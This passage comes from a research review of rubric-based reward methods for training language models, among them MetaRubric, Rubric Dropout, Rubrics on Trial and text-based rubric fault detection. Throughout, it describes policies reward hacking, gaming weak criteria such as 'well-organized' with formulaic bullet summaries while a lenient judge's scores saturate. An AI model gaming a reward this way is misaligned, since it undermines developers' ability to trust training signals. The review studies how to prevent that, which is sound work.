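One such error can make training reinforce an answer it should discourage. Suppose a group has three answers like A and one like B, graded on the six criteria that include warning signs. With correct grading, each A-type answer gets an advantage of −0.58 and B gets +1.73. If the judge wrongly credits one A-type answer with warning signs, that answer's advantage rises to +1 and B's falls to +1.

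In MetaRubric, the judge scores three things for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three. The method also revises unclear criteria, shifts weight toward requirements the policy often misses, and adds a reward based on whether a small model can answer questions from the response alone.

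On HealthBench Hard's accuracy criteria, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 2.5 to 3.2 points out of 100 with three small models. Dr. GRPO, which changes only how the algorithm calculates updates, produced most of the same gain and did slightly better than MetaRubric with one of the models. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points. Each result comes from a single run, and the best score was below 16, so the experiment provides little evidence about separating excellent answers.

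### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can exploit a weak criterion most easily when every training step rewards it. For example, a policy may satisfy "well-organized" by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the content. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random part of each rubric at every step, so the policy can't rely on any one criterion. They score all responses in a rollout group on the same remaining criteria to keep the scores comparable.

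GPT-4o-mini judged the models' responses during training, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded their answers to benchmark questions every 20 steps. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, with the late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Training | HealthBench Hard, best | HealthBench Hard, late | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
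| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| POW3R | 31.0 | 27.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

Late in training on medical questions, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was giving the policy 98% of the available points on its training prompts, so the rubric looked almost saturated. But the scores Claude gave the policy on HealthBench Hard were below 30% and falling. If a developer had responded by adding harder criteria but kept the same judge, they might only have given the policy more to exploit.

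POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria that separate the current responses, did slightly worse than using the rubric unchanged. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that POW3R concentrates the reward on criteria the policy is learning to game. One run is weak evidence for that explanation, but the result shows that separating responses more clearly doesn't guarantee better training.

Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak, so it would help little if a developer stopped training at the peak. Finding the peak usually takes a better judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't need one. The policy writes answers while it can see the rubric, and the signal measures how likely the policy would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. Because the signal tracks how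 well the policy has learned the rubric, it can't show whether the rubric rewards the wrong things.

Dropout also doesn't fix a bad criterion. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each criterion has the same relative influence on average as it would without dropout. Near a ceiling, dropout can remove the remaining signal. If the answers in a group differ only on the warning-signs criterion, dropping half the criteria at random removes that criterion about half the time, and the whole group then ties.

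Overlapping criteria weaken dropout, because a policy can earn the same reward from a near-copy of the dropped criterion. If two criteria measure the same thing and each is independently dropped half the time, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. A variant that drops similarly worded criteria together raised Claude's scores further at all three model sizes.

### Testing each criterion on synthetic pairs

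*Rubrics on Trial* keeps bad criteria out of the rubric with two editing tests. One removes a feature from a response that has it, and the other adds the feature to a strong response written without it.

The second test matters because removing a feature can damage a response in other ways. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the criterion requires at least two reasoning steps. One response meets it by ruling out 21 and 27, then showing that 29 is prime. Deleting those steps leaves only "Answer: (C)", so the original is clearly better. But a response written from scratch in one step could say that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting that reasoning into two steps would not improve it, so the criterion fails the second test.

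Yang, Pan and colleagues measured how often the finished rubrics picked the better response, averaged over nine sets of response pairs.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written in one step | 71.1% |
| New criteria accepted by comparing the wording of the rubrics | 74.3% |
| Refinement through differentiation | 76.0% |
| Test that removes the feature | 76.1% |
| Test that adds the feature | 77.3% |
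| Both tests | 79.2% |

Most of the nine sets cover mathematics, coding, reasoning, knowledge or safety. On the two chat sets, which are closer to open-ended writing, the full method scored about five points higher than refinement through differentiation. When it was used as a training reward for three small models, its length-adjusted lead on AlpacaEval 2.0 ranged from 2.8 points down to 0.2, with the smallest lead on the strongest model.

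This method comes closer than most to testing criteria on strong responses, since the second test starts from the best response the model can write. But if the model that picks the better version favors longer answers, a criterion that rewards length can pass both tests. Yang, Pan and colleagues also warn that the model may misjudge responses whose quality it can't verify, such as complex code.

### Combining several qualities in one score

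Qian and colleagues choose criteria by how they perform on six sample responses graded by two judges. Their October 2026 method scores a proposed set of criteria as

$$J=\alpha_D D+\alpha_A A+\alpha_S S-\lambda R$$

where $D$ measures how well the criteria separate responses, $A$ and $S$ measure two aspects of consistency between judges, and $R$ measures redundancy. The other symbols are weights. None of these terms rewards relevance, so the method first rejects criteria that are unclear, overlapping or irrelevant to the task.

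That check removed the invalid criteria that selection alone had let through, as expected, because the same validity test defined which criteria were invalid. Accuracy on 750 RubricBench pairs is a more independent measure. It rose only from 48.1% for criteria written directly to 49.9% with both steps, and each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points. A different judge reached 83% on the same benchmark with human-written criteria, so this formula seems to miss most of what makes a rubric accurate.

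The sample responses also range from strong to weak, so a criterion can have a high $D$ without separating the strong responses from each other. If two of the six are strong, two medium and two weak, a criterion that only the weak ones fail has a variance of 0.22, out of a maximum of 0.25.

A weighted sum lets one quality make up for another. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang and colleagues multiply four qualities instead:

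$$F=\text{discrimination}\times\text{reliability}\times\text{transfer}\times\text{orthogonality}$$

Each of the four qualities is scored between 0 and 1. Transfer measures whether the rubric still works on topics that weren't used to develop it, and orthogonality measures how little the criteria overlap. If three qualities score 0.9 and the fourth scores 0.1, their average is still 0.70, but their product is only 0.07.

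A model proposed changes to a set of seven criteria for emotional support, and the method kept those that raised $F$. The method added four criteria before it stopped improving. It repeatedly rejected proposals to drop the criterion for holding back advice, although dropping it would have reduced overlap. It also rejected a criterion about expressing uncertainty that the model had proposed five times.

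The product does not include agreement with human raters, which Huang and colleagues leave out deliberately because raters often disagree about emotional support. A criterion that measures length could score well on all four qualities. Some models write longer answers than others on every run and every topic, and they differ in length even when no other criterion covers it.

The original rubric was later checked against people's ratings, using real conversations between people seeking and giving support. The main judge's scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 with those of three other judges. But the judges' scores correlated at only 0.40 with the participants' own ratings of 64 conversations, and at 0.15 when calculated with a measure that handles ties better. The judges may therefore share preferences that people don't.

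In the highest-scoring group of conversations, the correlation with human judgments rose to 0.62. This is only weak evidence that the rubric can tell good responses from excellent ones, because the group is just part of a sample of 64. The supporters in these conversations were people, so the result doesn't show whether the rubric can rank strong responses from models.

### Finding faults in the rubric's text

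A developer may also be able to spot a bad criterion without any responses to grade. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) made 720 faulty versions of 60 rubrics written by experts. The faults included vague wording, duplicated criteria, missing criteria and criteria that are easy to game.

They then calculated 17 quality signals from each rubric's text. One of them, the content validity ratio, asks a panel of $N$ experts whether a criterion is essential. If $n$ say yes, the ratio is

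$$\frac{n-N/2}{N/2}$$

With five experts, a criterion about warning signs that all five call essential gets a ratio of +1, and a criterion about calf muscles that only one expert calls essential gets −0.6. The experts here are five roles played by GPT-5.5. The panel's average ratio fell sharply when Aich and colleagues made criteria easy to game, and fell further as they damaged more of the rubric.

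A simple classifier used the signals to name the fault correctly 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 named the fault correctly from the text 56.7% of the time. The comparison favors the classifier because it saw how the signals had changed from the undamaged rubric, while Claude saw only one version and also had to recognize undamaged ones. In practice, a developer with a faulty rubric has no clean copy to compare it with.

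Some signals can also be gamed. For example, merging several criteria into one made the rubric harder to apply but raised its average relevance, because a merged criterion relates to more of the task.

Among 48 of the original rubrics, 10 gave more weight to criteria that the simulated panel considered less essential. The human experts may have made mistakes, or GPT-5.5 may have misjudged their priorities. The study had no second group of experts, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

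The signals are probably least useful for separating strong responses, because they don't measure whether a criterion ranks responses correctly. Asking which criteria are essential may even favor the wrong ones. Any panel would call "The information is correct" essential, although nearly every strong response meets it. The details that make a good answer excellent are often not essential, so a developer who kept only the essential criteria could produce a rubric that saturates sooner.
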